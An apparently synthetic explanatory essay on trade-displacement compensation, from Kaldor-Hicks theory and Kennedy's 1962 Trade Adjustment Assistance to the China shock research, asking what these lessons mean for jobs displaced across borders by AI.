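# What trade-shock compensation teaches about jobs that AI displaces across borders

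## Why governments promised to compensate workers who lose from trade

Trade compensation is public money for people who lose work or income because their country has opened its market to foreign goods. The best-known scheme is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which the United States created in 1962 to give income support and training to workers who lost jobs to trade. Its supporters reasoned that a country that gains from trade overall can afford to look after the minority who lose their jobs to it. But the money never reached many of the workers it was meant for. Leibenluft (2026) reviews this history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* because artificial intelligence may soon put a new group of workers in the same position.

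A worker is displaced when they lose their job because the employer no longer needs the work done in that place, or no longer needs a person to do it. Workers dismissed for theft or bad work are not displaced, and nobody has proposed trade compensation for them.

### How a country gains while some of its workers lose

Since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, economists have explained the gains from trade by comparative advantage, the idea that a country does best to make the goods for which it gives up the least of everything else. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, illustrate it with two imaginary economies, called Japan and Spain, and two goods, x and y. Japan can make at most 8 units of either good, so it gives up one y for each extra x. Spain can make at most 2 of x or 4 of y, so it gives up two y for each extra x.

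Suppose that each country splits its effort evenly between two goods, x and y, and does not trade. Japan makes 4 of each and Spain makes 1 x and 2 y, for a total of 5 x and 6 y. If Spain instead makes only y, and Japan makes 5 x and 3 y, the total is 5 x and 7 y. The extra unit of y took no extra work, and the two countries can share it by trading.

That arithmetic doesn't cover wages, though. Spain no longer makes any x, and the Spaniards who were good at making it have to find other work, possibly at lower pay. Trade can also hurt people who don't change jobs. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved in 1941 that, in a standard model of trade, opening the border lowers the real earnings of whatever is scarce at home, be it land, capital or labour. The United States has more capital per worker than China, so on this theory cheap Chinese goods that take a lot of labour to make should raise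 American national income but lower the pay of American factory workers.

Samuelson knew this but played it down. Glick and Lozada quote the 1961 edition of his textbook, which allowed the argument an "iota of possible truth" but set it aside on the ground that labour is flexible and has many alternative uses. A textile worker might suffer, but workers as a whole would probably come out ahead. The case for compensation depends on how flexible labour really is. If displaced workers soon find comparable jobs, their losses are temporary and compensation is a courtesy, but if they don't, someone has to explain why the gain justified their losses.

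### The compensation principle

By the 1930s, many economists who wanted to recommend free trade had accepted that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. If they could not weigh a bread-buyer's gain against a landlord's loss, they had no scientific ground for favouring free trade or any other reform that hurt somebody, and nearly every reform does.

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor proposed a solution, using the example of Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept out foreign grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and reduced landowners' income.

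1. The reform raises the total amount that the country has to consume.
2. The people who gain could therefore make good the whole loss of the people who lose, and still have something left over.
3. So an economist can recommend the reform without comparing anyone's satisfaction with anyone else's. Whether the losers actually get the money is a political question.

On the third point, Kaldor wrote that "the fate of the landlords is wholly irrelevant" to the case for free trade, because the benefits would remain even if the landlords received full compensation for their losses.

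*Welfare economics*, a 2014 post on the blog Interfluidity, gives the example of a country that produces 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth without trade. With trade, it makes only wine, sells some of it abroad, and ends up with 60 bottles and 50 bolts. But the skilled cloth-makers now pick grapes for much lower pay. The post gives only the totals, so we can suppose that the wine-growers and cloth-makers are groups of equal size that start with equal shares, and that the wine-growers take most of the new wealth.

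| | Wine-growers have | Cloth-makers have | Country has |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 25 bottles, 20 bolts | 25 bottles, 20 bolts | 50 bottles, 40 bolts |
| Trade, no compensation | 45 bottles, 38 bolts | 15 bottles, 12 bolts | 60 bottles, 50 bolts |
| Trade, and the growers hand over 12 bottles and 10 bolts | 33 bottles, 28 bolts | 27 bottles, 22 bolts | 60 bottles, 50 bolts |

With the transfer, both groups are better off than they were without trade. The reform passes Kaldor's test because the transfer is possible, even if the growers hand over nothing and the cloth-makers are left with three-fifths of what they had before. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, calls this compensation "a theoretical possibility, not a fact".

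John Hicks developed the same test, now usually called the Kaldor-Hicks test, but he worried more than Kaldor did about the cloth-makers. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) observed that past reforms had usually gone through amid a clash of interests, so that "compensation has not been given". He added that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. Hicks did not think that losers always deserve payment. Some had taken risks they should have allowed for, and the taxes that pay for compensation can reduce output, sometimes enough that a small reform is not worth having. But he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure that would make it roughly harmless.

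Glick and Lozada reject the principle outright. They argue that even if free trade is good when the losers are compensated, it does not follow that free trade is good without compensation. A buyer who pays for a car makes a fair bargain, but that does not justify driving the car away without paying. Kaldor's defenders can reply that an economist's job is to show how to increase total income, and that compensation is a matter for legislatures. That division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the moral case for trade depend on what legislatures have actually done.

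In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a more technical fault in Kaldor's test. When a reform gives a country more of one good and less of another, the reform can pass the test, and once it has happened, reversing it can pass too. The wine-and-cloth country avoids this problem because it ends up with more of both goods, but few real reforms have that result.

The Americans who gained from the China shock could probably have afforded to compensate those who lost. The shock was the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports, fastest from 2000 to 2007, and its effects on the workers and places that made competing goods. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, cites an estimate by the economists Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that American consumers saved about $411,000 for every manufacturing job the imports eliminated, which is several years of factory wages. Even David Autor, David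 Dorn and Gordon Hanson, the economists who named the shock, found after counting these savings that only 82 of 722 local labour markets, with 6.3% of the population, lost on balance. These estimates average over people within each place, so a town can come out ahead while its former furniture workers do not. The difficulty was that the gain reached people as slightly lower prices in the shops. Few shoppers would have noticed it, and a tax on it would have been a tax on almost everybody.

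### From a principle to a promise

The political version came from David McDonald, the president of the United Steelworkers union. In 1954, as a member of President Eisenhower's commission on foreign economic policy, he proposed help for workers who lost their jobs to trade. The commission voted the idea down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, put a similar proposal into a bill, and according to Leibenluft the promise later helped him win organised labour's endorsement for president.

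On 25 January 1962, Kennedy asked Congress mainly for power to halve tariffs in negotiations, and to go further with the European Common Market. He called compensation an "essential part" of the proposal (House Committee on Ways and Means, *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, 1962). He argued that if the nation chose, for its own purposes, to avoid higher tariffs, the people injured by foreign competition should not have to "bear the full brunt of the impact". Just as the government had helped soldiers return to civilian life and factories convert to war production and back, he said, it had "an obligation to render assistance" to those who suffered from national trade policy. Workers would get up to 65% of their average weekly wage for up to a year, with 13 more weeks for those over 60, plus training and help with moving to where the jobs were.

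Kennedy promised help for what he thought was a small problem. He estimated that a sharp rise in imports might hurt less than half of 1% of all workers, and he expected most affected firms to face no more adjustment than they already went through every few years. He also said the emphasis was on "adjustment" more than "assistance". Despite this modest scale, the government approved none of the 26 applications that arrived in the first six years.

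### Which losses call for special treatment

Most people who lose a job get ordinary unemployment insurance, if they get anything. Leibenluft names three features that distinguish the losses for which governments have created special programmes.

- The loss is **large**. It means long unemployment, a steep fall in income or a closed business, often with knock-on harm to neighbours who sold things to the people concerned. A few weeks between similar jobs would not count.
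- It is **concentrated** on people whom an administrator can identify, by their industry, their occupation or the place where they live. Without this there is nobody in particular to compensate, and a general tax cut or a better safety net would do as well.
- It is **persistent**, and outlasts any short transition. This is what separates it from a layoff in a recession, when the same factory may be hiring again within a year.

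Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that the China shock caused the loss of 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The loss was modest relative to the whole American labour market but very large in the towns that made furniture or textiles. In 2019, manufacturing workers from the exposed places were still earning less than comparable workers elsewhere.

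Leibenluft also argues that losing a job, an income and some standing in a town harms people in a way that never having had them does not, which is why adjustment programmes differ from programmes against poverty. One can accept this and still be uncomfortable that it gives a former steelworker a claim that someone the steel mill never hired does not have.

The cause of the loss is more contentious. Suppose a chair factory in North Carolina loses its orders because shops fill up with cheaper Chinese chairs. Its workers lose their jobs to import competition, which is pressure on domestic producers from foreign goods sold in the same market. If the company sells as many chairs as ever but moves the sewing to Mexico and the billing to India, the cause is offshoring, which means moving tasks or services once done at home to workers in another country, inside the same firm or through a supplier.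 If it buys a machine that cuts and stitches the fabric, the cause is automation, which need not involve another country.

In real factories these causes overlap. A company may buy the machine because the Chinese chairs have cut its margins, and then it is hard to know whether the imports or the machine eliminated the upholsterer's job. Hanson wrote in 2021, in a passage the Cato Institute quotes, that job loss leaves the same scars "whether imports, robots, or a virus is responsible", and that the response should not depend on the cause. American law has usually made aid depend on the cause. It did not cover workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada until the 1990s, or service workers until 2009.

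Kennedy had already relied on a principled reason for drawing such lines. In his 1962 message, he mentioned "city workers displaced by technological change" among the people who would need new jobs, but he reserved the special allowances for those whom imports put out of work, because the government had decided to cut the tariff but had not decided to invent the machines. The disagreement is therefore about whether compensation should depend on harm or on responsibility. If it depends on harm, the cause of the job loss hardly matters, but if it depends on responsibility, the worker's claim rests entirely on the cause, and the worker will have to prove it.

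### Where AI strains the argument

AI can combine automation and offshoring in one event, and an employer's decision in one country can eliminate jobs in another. Cross-border AI displacement is job loss in one country that results from the use or supply of AI in another, or from AI making foreign workers easier to hire. For example, an American insurer might hand its customer calls to a chatbot and end its contract with a call centre in Manila. The Filipino agents would lose their jobs to automation in the United States. Or an accounting firm in Ohio might find that bookkeepers in India, using AI to draft letters and look up American tax rules, can now do work that it used to keep at home. In that case, the job losses would be in Ohio.

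Kaldor's argument works for the Ohio case because the firm that saves the money and the bookkeepers who lose their salaries are under the same government, which can tax one and pay the other. Kaldor did not dwell on this condition, but Hicks came close to stating it when he supposed that compensation would go "through the public revenue". The textbook case against tariffs, as Glick and Lozada present it, also depends on a shared government. The government that removes the tariff taxes the consumers who gain, collecting slightly more than domestic producers lose, and gives the money to those producers.

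No government has authority over both the insurer and the agents in Manila. The insurer, its customers and probably the company that built the chatbot are in the United States, and the Philippine treasury has no obvious way to tax their savings. The Philippines may not have enough winners of its own to pay the agents either, because losing export income may leave the country poorer overall. Even step 1 of Kaldor's argument, that the national total grows, is then in doubt for the Philippines.

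American trade policy never faced this difficulty with its own workers, because Congress could tax the people who bought the cheaper chairs and pay the people who used to make the more expensive ones. The trade record is therefore evidence of what a government does when it has power over both groups. Once AI moves the losses abroad, the question to test is whether anything can replace that power.

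## How Chinese imports reduced jobs in particular places

A government that wants to compensate the people who lose from trade has to know who they are. David Autor's *Trade and labor markets*, published in IZA World of Labor, summarises what most economists thought around 2000. They expected that if imports closed a factory, its workers would move to other towns or industries, and pay would fall slightly for all low-skilled workers. On this view, closing the furniture factories in Hickory, North Carolina, would hurt a furniture worker there about as much as a similarly skilled service worker in Houston.

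Imports from China rose from 0.7% of US manufacturing absorption in 1991 to 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). Absorption is the total that American buyers purchase, measured as domestic shipments plus imports minus exports.

Chinese exports grew mostly because of changes inside China. The government let private and foreign firms operate, more than 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities, and manufacturing productivity rose by about 8% a year between 1998 and 2007. American policy also contributed. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. The Cato Institute notes that Chinese goods had faced the same low American tariffs since 1980, subject to yearly renewal. It cites an estimate by Kyle Handley and Nuno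 Limão that ending the uncertainty over renewal accounts for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Anyone who bases compensation on the government's responsibility, as Kennedy did, has to decide whether it should also cover job losses from the other two-thirds.

### Measuring a town's exposure

To test the old consensus, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. They asked whether the zones that made the same goods as China lost more jobs than the others.

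The economists needed to measure how much import competition each zone faced. Imported chairs, for example, are sold all over the country, and nobody records which upholsterers lost their jobs because of them. So the economists divided the imports among the zones according to where the competing jobs were.

1. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, take the growth in American imports from China, in dollars.
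2. Assign each zone a slice of that growth equal to its share of the industry's national workforce at the start of the period. A zone with 1% of the country's furniture workers gets 1% of the growth in furniture imports.
3. Add up the zone's slices and divide by the number of people who work there.

As a formula:

exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in zone i, Lⱼ is the number of workers in industry j nationally, Lᵢ is the total number of workers in zone i, and ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports from China in industry j.

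Larkfield and Stowbridge are two invented towns. Each has 10,000 workers, 3,000 of them in factories. Larkfield mostly makes furniture and Stowbridge mostly processes food. In this example, the country has 500,000 furniture workers, and furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, or $20,000 per furniture worker. The country also has 1.5 million food workers, and food imports grow by $1.5 billion, or $1,000 per food worker.

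| | Larkfield | Stowbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Food workers | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Furniture imports assigned | $40 million | $4 million |
| Food imports assigned | $1 million | $2.8 million |
| Exposure per worker | $4,100 | $680 |

The towns have equally large factory workforces, but Larkfield has six times the exposure. Real zones also differ in exposure mainly because of what their factories make. The size of a zone's manufacturing sector accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure in the median zone grew at a rate of $2,110 per worker per decade.

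Exposure measures the pressure that imports put on a town. Larkfield's exposure was $4,100, but finding out whether it lost jobs takes a separate comparison. Published measures of AI exposure have the same limit. In later papers, the same economists replaced dollars per worker with import penetration. They divided the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by the industry's initial absorption, then averaged over industries, weighting each one by its share of local jobs.

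The most exposed zones are in the Southeast, north of the Deep South, and in the Midwest outside the big cities. Factories had moved there in the mid-twentieth century from the older industrial cities. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) lists the 38 zones with the largest implied falls in employment. In 33 of them, manufacturing provided more than a quarter of the jobs in 2000, compared with 15.4% in the median zone. Fewer than a fifth of working-age adults had a college education in 33 of the 38 zones.

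### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

A simple comparison of import exposure with job losses understates the harm from Chinese competition, because imports also rise when Americans buy more of everything. When Chinese factories become better and cheaper, American furniture-makers lose orders. But when Americans buy more houses, they buy more furniture from all suppliers, so imports and American furniture jobs rise together.

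To isolate the change in Chinese supply, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that affects American jobs only through American imports. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports in each industry to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese furniture rise sharply in all these countries and the United States, the cause is probably in China. They also used each zone's industry mix from ten years earlier, in case some firms had already cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition.

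They then predicted each zone's exposure from the exports to the eight countries and related job changes to the predicted part alone. An extra $1,000 of exposure per worker goes with a fall in manufacturing employment of 0.17% of the working-age population in the raw data, and 0.60% when only the predicted exposure is used.

The method is valid only if nothing else that affected American factory jobs also affected Chinese sales in the other eight countries. The economists discuss several ways this assumption could fail.

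- Rich countries may have had the same booms at the same time. Many had housing booms in the 2000s, and all of them bought more electronics. This would make the harm look smaller than it was. When the economists left out steel, flat glass and cement, the estimate barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.57, and when they left out computers it rose to 0.68.
- American factories may have fallen behind on their own, so that Europeans as well as Americans switched to Chinese goods. Autor and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that productivity in American manufacturing was growing by 3.9% a year, which is hardly a collapse, while China's grew about twice as fast.
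- New machines may have weakened labour-intensive factories in every rich country at once and so opened the market to China. They cannot exclude this either. But China accounted for three-quarters of the growth in manufacturing output in low- and middle-income countries between 1992 and 2007, and if rich countries' machines had been the cause, one would expect other poor countries to have gained more.

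They also checked whether exposure in the 1990s and 2000s predicted changes in factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, before many Chinese goods arrived. If imports caused the later job losses, it should not. In the 1970s, the zones that would later face the most Chinese competition were gaining factory jobs relative to other zones. In the 1980s they lost a few, but too few to distinguish from chance. This is fairly good evidence that these places were not already declining.

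The Cato Institute cites a more serious technical criticism by Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei. They identified a flaw in the 2013 method and concluded that, with a more robust method, the same data do not show that Chinese imports substantially reduced manufacturing employment. Autor and colleagues reported in 2021 that other refinements to this type of instrument leave their main conclusions unchanged, but this does not fully answer the criticism. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott provide stronger support for those conclusions. They also found job losses, using the end of the yearly uncertainty over Chinese tariffs as their source of variation instead of exports to the eight countries.

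### The gap between more and less exposed places

According to the 2013 estimate, an extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker over a decade reduces the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Larkfield's exposure is $3,420 per worker higher than Stowbridge's, so its share should fall by about 2 points more. If each town has 15,000 people of working age, Larkfield should lose about 300 more factory jobs than Stowbridge.

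Autor and colleagues compared a zone at the 25th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 75th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed zone lost 4.5% more of its manufacturing workers. The share of its population in work fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and weekly earnings fell by 0.8% more. People did not leave the exposed zones in significant numbers, at least at first, and the losses remained concentrated there.

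Automation was also eliminating jobs, and the economists accounted for it separately. Zones with many routine jobs, the kind computers can take over, lost more factory work regardless of their exposure to Chinese imports. But automation and imports mostly affected different places, and the effect of imports remained after this adjustment for automation.

To estimate the national effect, Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the average rise in exposure across the country. This attributes to China 33% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population in the 1990s and 55% of the fall from 2000 to 2007. They thought these figures were too high because the method treats all the growth in imports as the result of Chinese supply, which they calculated explained only 48% of the variation in exposure. They therefore scaled the figures down to 16% (548,000 jobs)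 and 26% (982,000 jobs). People often mix up the two calculations. The Cato Institute's essay, for instance, pairs the 982,000 jobs with 55% instead of 26%.

### From a gap to a national total

Multiplying up in this way requires an assumption that the regression cannot supply. It shows that Larkfield did worse than Stowbridge by 300 jobs, but all of the following would produce the same gap:

- Larkfield loses 300 jobs and Stowbridge loses none, so the two towns together lose 300.
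- Larkfield loses 100 and Stowbridge gains 200, perhaps because its food plants can buy cheaper machinery or sell more abroad. Together they gain 100.
- Larkfield loses 500 and Stowbridge loses 200, because people across the country have less to spend. Together they lose 700.

Autor and colleagues acknowledged this in 2013. They thought a national loss was likely because trade was so lopsided. If China had spent all its export earnings on foreign goods, American regions that made those goods could have hired more people. Instead, China ran an average current-account surplus of 5% of its GDP in the 2000s, while the United States ran a deficit of 5% of its own.

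Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, broke the national effect into parts. Factories that compete with imports lose jobs directly. Their suppliers lose orders, since a closed furniture factory buys no lumber, fabric or woodworking machinery. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts shops and restaurants. Other employers may offset some of these losses by hiring the laid-off workers.

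To estimate the direct job losses, the economists compared 392 manufacturing industries nationwide instead of comparing places. They estimated that if Chinese import penetration had stopped growing after 1999, the United States would have had 560,000 more manufacturing jobs in 2011. That is about 10% of the actual fall, from 17.2 million to 11.4 million. To include losses among suppliers, they used national data on which industries buy from which, tracing each supplier's sales to its buyers and their buyers. Iron-ore mines, for example, sell 83% of their output to manufacturers. With suppliers included, the estimated loss rose to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy.

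Comparing industries cannot capture the drop in local spending or the new jobs that laid-off workers find, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared commuting zones. If other employers were hiring the former factory workers, industries with no exposure to China should have grown faster in the hardest-hit zones than elsewhere. They found almost no such effect. From the zone comparison, they estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

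They regard the lower, industry-based figure as a minimum because it leaves out jobs lost to the national fall in spending. That is plausible, but they admit in a footnote that some industries may have expanded in other regions as a result, and a comparison of local markets would miss the jobs gained there.

Economists can also model the whole economy with and without China's growth. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, did this for more than a thousand American labour markets, each a combination of a state and a sector. They estimated that the China shock eliminated 0.55 million manufacturing jobs, 16% of the decline from 2000 to 2007, and that the country gained overall. Such totals depend heavily on how economists set up the model. Their 2015 draft, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, put the loss at about 1 million.

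| Source | Method | Period | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Compare commuting zones, then scale up | 2000–2007 | 982,000 in manufacturing |
| Caliendo and colleagues | Model of the whole economy | 2000–2007 | 550,000 in manufacturing |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Compare industries, direct effect only | 1999–2011 | 560,000 in manufacturing |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Compare industries, with suppliers | 1999–2011 | 985,000 in manufacturing, 1.98 million in all |
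| Acemoglu and colleagues | Compare commuting zones | 1999–2011 | 2.4 million in all |

China does not account for most of the decline in American manufacturing employment in any of these estimates, and Caliendo and Parro reach the same conclusion in a review of the research. The case for compensation does not depend on China having caused most of the decline, because it rests largely on how concentrated the losses were.

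The models understate that concentration. In the model by Caliendo and colleagues, workers can move between states and industries at a cost, and most of the adjustment is over in about thirteen years. When Autor and colleagues compared models of this type with their own estimates in 2021, the models produced only a quarter of the spread in income changes between places found in the data. Economists who trust a model's total therefore have reason to doubt what it implies about who lost.

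### Cheaper inputs, exports and new service jobs

Chinese imports included parts and materials as well as finished goods such as chairs, and an American factory that bought cheaper components might have hired more people. The Cato Institute cites work by Zhi Wang and colleagues, who counted effects along the whole supply chain and found that employment and wages rose overall, even in regions where manufacturing shrank a lot.

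Other researchers have mostly not found gains on this scale in the United States. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked for an effect on industries that buy from exposed ones, their estimates were imprecise and changed sign between versions of the analysis. Autor and colleagues describe evidence from French firms which suggests that the type of import matters. Those firms cut jobs when China sold goods like the ones they exported, but not when it sold goods like the ones they bought as inputs.

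American manufacturing exports to China grew from a low base, rising by $71 billion between 2000 and 2012, while manufacturing imports from China rose by $292 billion. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that American exports as a whole supported manufacturing jobs, but that the growth in exports to China had no detectable effect on those jobs.

The evidence for new service jobs is better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau records in *The China Shock Revisited* (2024) and found that places exposed to Chinese imports shifted from manufacturing to services, mostly within the same firms. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from establishments that stayed open but changed their main activity to research, management or wholesaling. A site that stops making lamps and starts designing and importing them counts as a loss of manufacturing jobs, even if it still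 employs many people.

These gains reached few of the places that needed them. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the same research, firms with more than 1,000 employees provided about three-quarters of the new service jobs. The switching took place almost entirely in areas with many college graduates, mainly large cities and the West Coast, so a laid-off furniture worker in Hickory could not easily take a research job in Seattle.

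Critics also argue that the jobs would have gone anyway. Many of the industries were already struggling, and Chinese goods partly replaced goods from other Asian countries. The Pacific Rim's share of American imports hardly changed between 1990 and 2017. The critics are probably right about some factories over a long enough period. Autor and colleagues reply that a town can adjust to losing its factories over thirty years in ways it cannot over seven. They add that technological change did not obviously speed up after 2001, when the job losses did.

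### What consumers gained

Most economists think the United States gained overall from the China shock, mainly because of lower prices. How many places lost on balance depends on the size of that gain, which is uncertain.

In whole-economy models, the average gain is about 0.2% of real income. Jaravel and Sager, who estimated the $411,000 saved per lost job, measured the gain more directly, from changes in consumer prices as imports grew. Using their results, Autor and colleagues calculated in 2021 that Chinese imports after 2000 reduced consumer prices by 1.25%, about six times the gain in the models. They then compared each estimate of the gain with the fall in income in each commuting zone.

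| Assumed gain | Zones that still lost | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22%, as in the models | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44%, double the models | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25%, from consumer prices | 82 | 6.3% |

Defenders of trade usually quote the last row. David Dorn and Peter Levell estimated price effects for Britain about half as large as those Jaravel and Sager found for the United States. If the American effect was really that size, between 6% and 16% of Americans lived in places that lost on balance.

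It is also unclear who gained most. The Cato Institute argues that low- and middle-income households did, because prices fell furthest at shops like Walmart and Target. Autor and colleagues cite Kirill Borusyak and Jaravel's finding that rich and poor households spend about the same share of their money on imports, so cheaper imports help them about equally. In either case, the people who lost factory jobs did not get a larger discount than anyone else.

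### Why Germany and Japan lost fewer jobs

Local studies in Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Britain, Italy and Australia found that regions whose industries competed with Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs, as in the United States. But the national results differed, mainly because some countries exported much more to China than others did.

Autor and colleagues (2013) report that the United States imported $330 billion of goods from China in 2007 and sold China $57 billion, or about $17 for every $100 bought. The eight countries in their instrument, including Germany and Japan, imported $263 billion and sold China $197 billion, or about $75 for every $100.

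Germany made machine tools and cars, which China's new factories and richer consumers wanted, and imported mostly labour-intensive goods. Job growth in exporting regions made up for losses in regions that competed with imports. Switzerland also expanded its exports to China and had smaller losses, according to Autor and colleagues, while Britain, which did not, had losses like those in the United States.

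In Japan, the areas whose industries saw the most growth in Chinese imports gained jobs. Much of what they imported was parts and materials, which made their products cheaper to produce, and their exports were also growing. A study of several countries by Kozo Kiyota and colleagues found sizeable job gains from imported inputs in Japan, South Korea and Germany, but none in the United States, Britain or France. American critics of the China shock research had expected such gains in the United States.

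Germany's export boom did not protect workers who started out in industries that competed with Chinese goods. Their earnings grew more slowly than those of comparable workers in other industries, as also happened in the United States. The boom gave Germany more money to compensate them, but the workers who benefited from it were in industries such as cars, not textiles.

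## Why the places recovered jobs and the displaced workers did not

In Germany the winners and losers from trade worked in different industries, but in the United States they mostly belonged to different generations. By 2019, the US commuting zones most exposed to Chinese competition had more than regained the jobs they had lost relative to less exposed zones. But the people who had worked in their factories in 2000 filled few of the new jobs.

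### Following the same people from 2000 to 2019

A census can show that a town's factory jobs fell from 3,000 to 2,000 over some years, but not what happened to the other 1,000 workers. *Places versus People*, by Autor and colleagues, follows individual workers through the pay records that American employers send their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau replaces each worker's name with a permanent code, which the economists used to link the pay records to census answers, tax forms and the government's list of Social Security numbers. The linked records show where each person worked each year, in which industry and for how much, along with the person's age, sex and race and whether they were born abroad.

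The records cover workers aged 18 to 64 in 43 states, with Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi among those missing. Someone who becomes self-employed or moves to a missing state looks jobless in the data, but a check against tax returns showed that most people who dropped out of the records had stopped working.

Data like these let the economists divide the change in a local workforce into four channels. An example would be a woman who made furniture in Hickory in 2000.

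- **Joblessness.** By 2019 she has no job. In the other direction, someone without a job in 2000 has found one in Hickory.
- **Change of sector.** She now works in a Hickory hospital, or a hospital worker has moved to the factory.
- **Migration.** She has a job in another commuting zone, or someone from another zone now works in Hickory.
- **Ageing.** She has turned 65, or someone who was a child in 2000 has grown up and started work there.

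Each channel has an inflow and an outflow, and the four differences add up exactly to the change in the number of jobs:

change in jobs = Σ (inflow − outflow), summed over the four channels

### How the jobs came back

The economists related each of these flows to a zone's exposure to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. The table gives the effects they reported for one standard deviation of exposure (a typical distance between a zone and the average), in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000. The last column applies these effects to an invented town the size of Larkfield, with 15,000 people of working age.

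| | By 2010 | By 2019 | Jobs in the town by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.84 | −1.38 | −207 |
| Other work | +0.52 | +3.49 | +524 |
| All work | −0.32 | +2.11 | +317 |

The factory jobs did not come back, and the gap in manufacturing employment between more and less exposed places was still growing in 2019, long after Chinese imports had levelled off. Jobs outside manufacturing had made up about 60% of the loss by 2010 and then grew quickly, mostly after 2014. The estimate of the overall gain has a standard error of 1.04 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points.

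The share of people with a job did not recover in the same way. For each standard deviation of exposure, it was 1.36 percentage points lower in 2010 and 0.98 points lower in 2019. The 2019 figure alone is too imprecise to rule out chance, but an earlier paper also found a lasting loss. *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, by Autor and colleagues, estimated that import competition had lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 1.54 points by 2019, and that 86% of that loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate.

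A place can have more jobs and a lower employment rate if its population grows faster than its jobs. If 10,000 of the town's 15,000 working-age people had jobs in 2000, its employment rate was 66.7%. For the town to have 317 more jobs and a rate about one point lower, its working-age population must be around 15,700, or nearly 5% larger. This is consistent with population counts, which show the working-age population growing about 5% more per standard deviation of exposure, or 3% after allowing for population trends before 1990.

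### Who took the new jobs

The next table breaks down the same changes by channel, in the same units. A positive number means the channel added jobs in exposed places relative to other places, because more people came in or fewer left.

| Channel | Manufacturing | Other work | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joblessness | −0.11 | +0.73 | +0.62 |
| Change of sector | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Migration | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
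| Ageing | −0.90 | +2.68 | +1.78 |
| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 | +2.11 |

Workers moving between sectors account for only about 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6% of the job growth elsewhere. In the invented town, former factory workers fill about 30 of the 524 new jobs.

Ageing accounts for most of the change in both columns. More than half of the manufacturing decline comes from people who were under 18 in 2000 and did not go into factories as earlier generations had. They were overwhelmingly without college degrees, and mostly men. Someone who left school in Hickory in 2006 and never got a furniture job lost out because of the China shock, but a scheme for displaced workers would not pay him because no employer had laid him off.

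Young people also took most of the new jobs outside manufacturing, but they came from different groups. A large share were native-born Hispanic workers, while fewer young white workers entered work of any kind in exposed places. Almost all the adults who came in from joblessness were immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Women gained nearly three-quarters of the net new jobs, and people with four-year degrees gained about nine-tenths. Employment among people without degrees did not catch up with that in less exposed places until 2019.

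The new work also paid less. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs were in the top two-thirds of the national earnings distribution. Of the net new jobs, 62% were in the bottom third and only 6% in the top third. The largest gains were in health care and education, followed by retail, mostly grocery stores and supercentres, and then restaurants and hotels. The number of people without degrees in top-third jobs was still well below the level in comparable places.

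Federal benefits may explain how a town that sells less to the rest of the country can pay for more nurses and teachers. Autor and colleagues suggest that older factory workers stayed, retired and began to draw Social Security and Medicare. This money would then pay for local health care, and the graduates and immigrants who came to provide that care would bring children who needed schools. The hypothesis fits the growth the economists found in the numbers of children and people over 65, but they did not trace the money.

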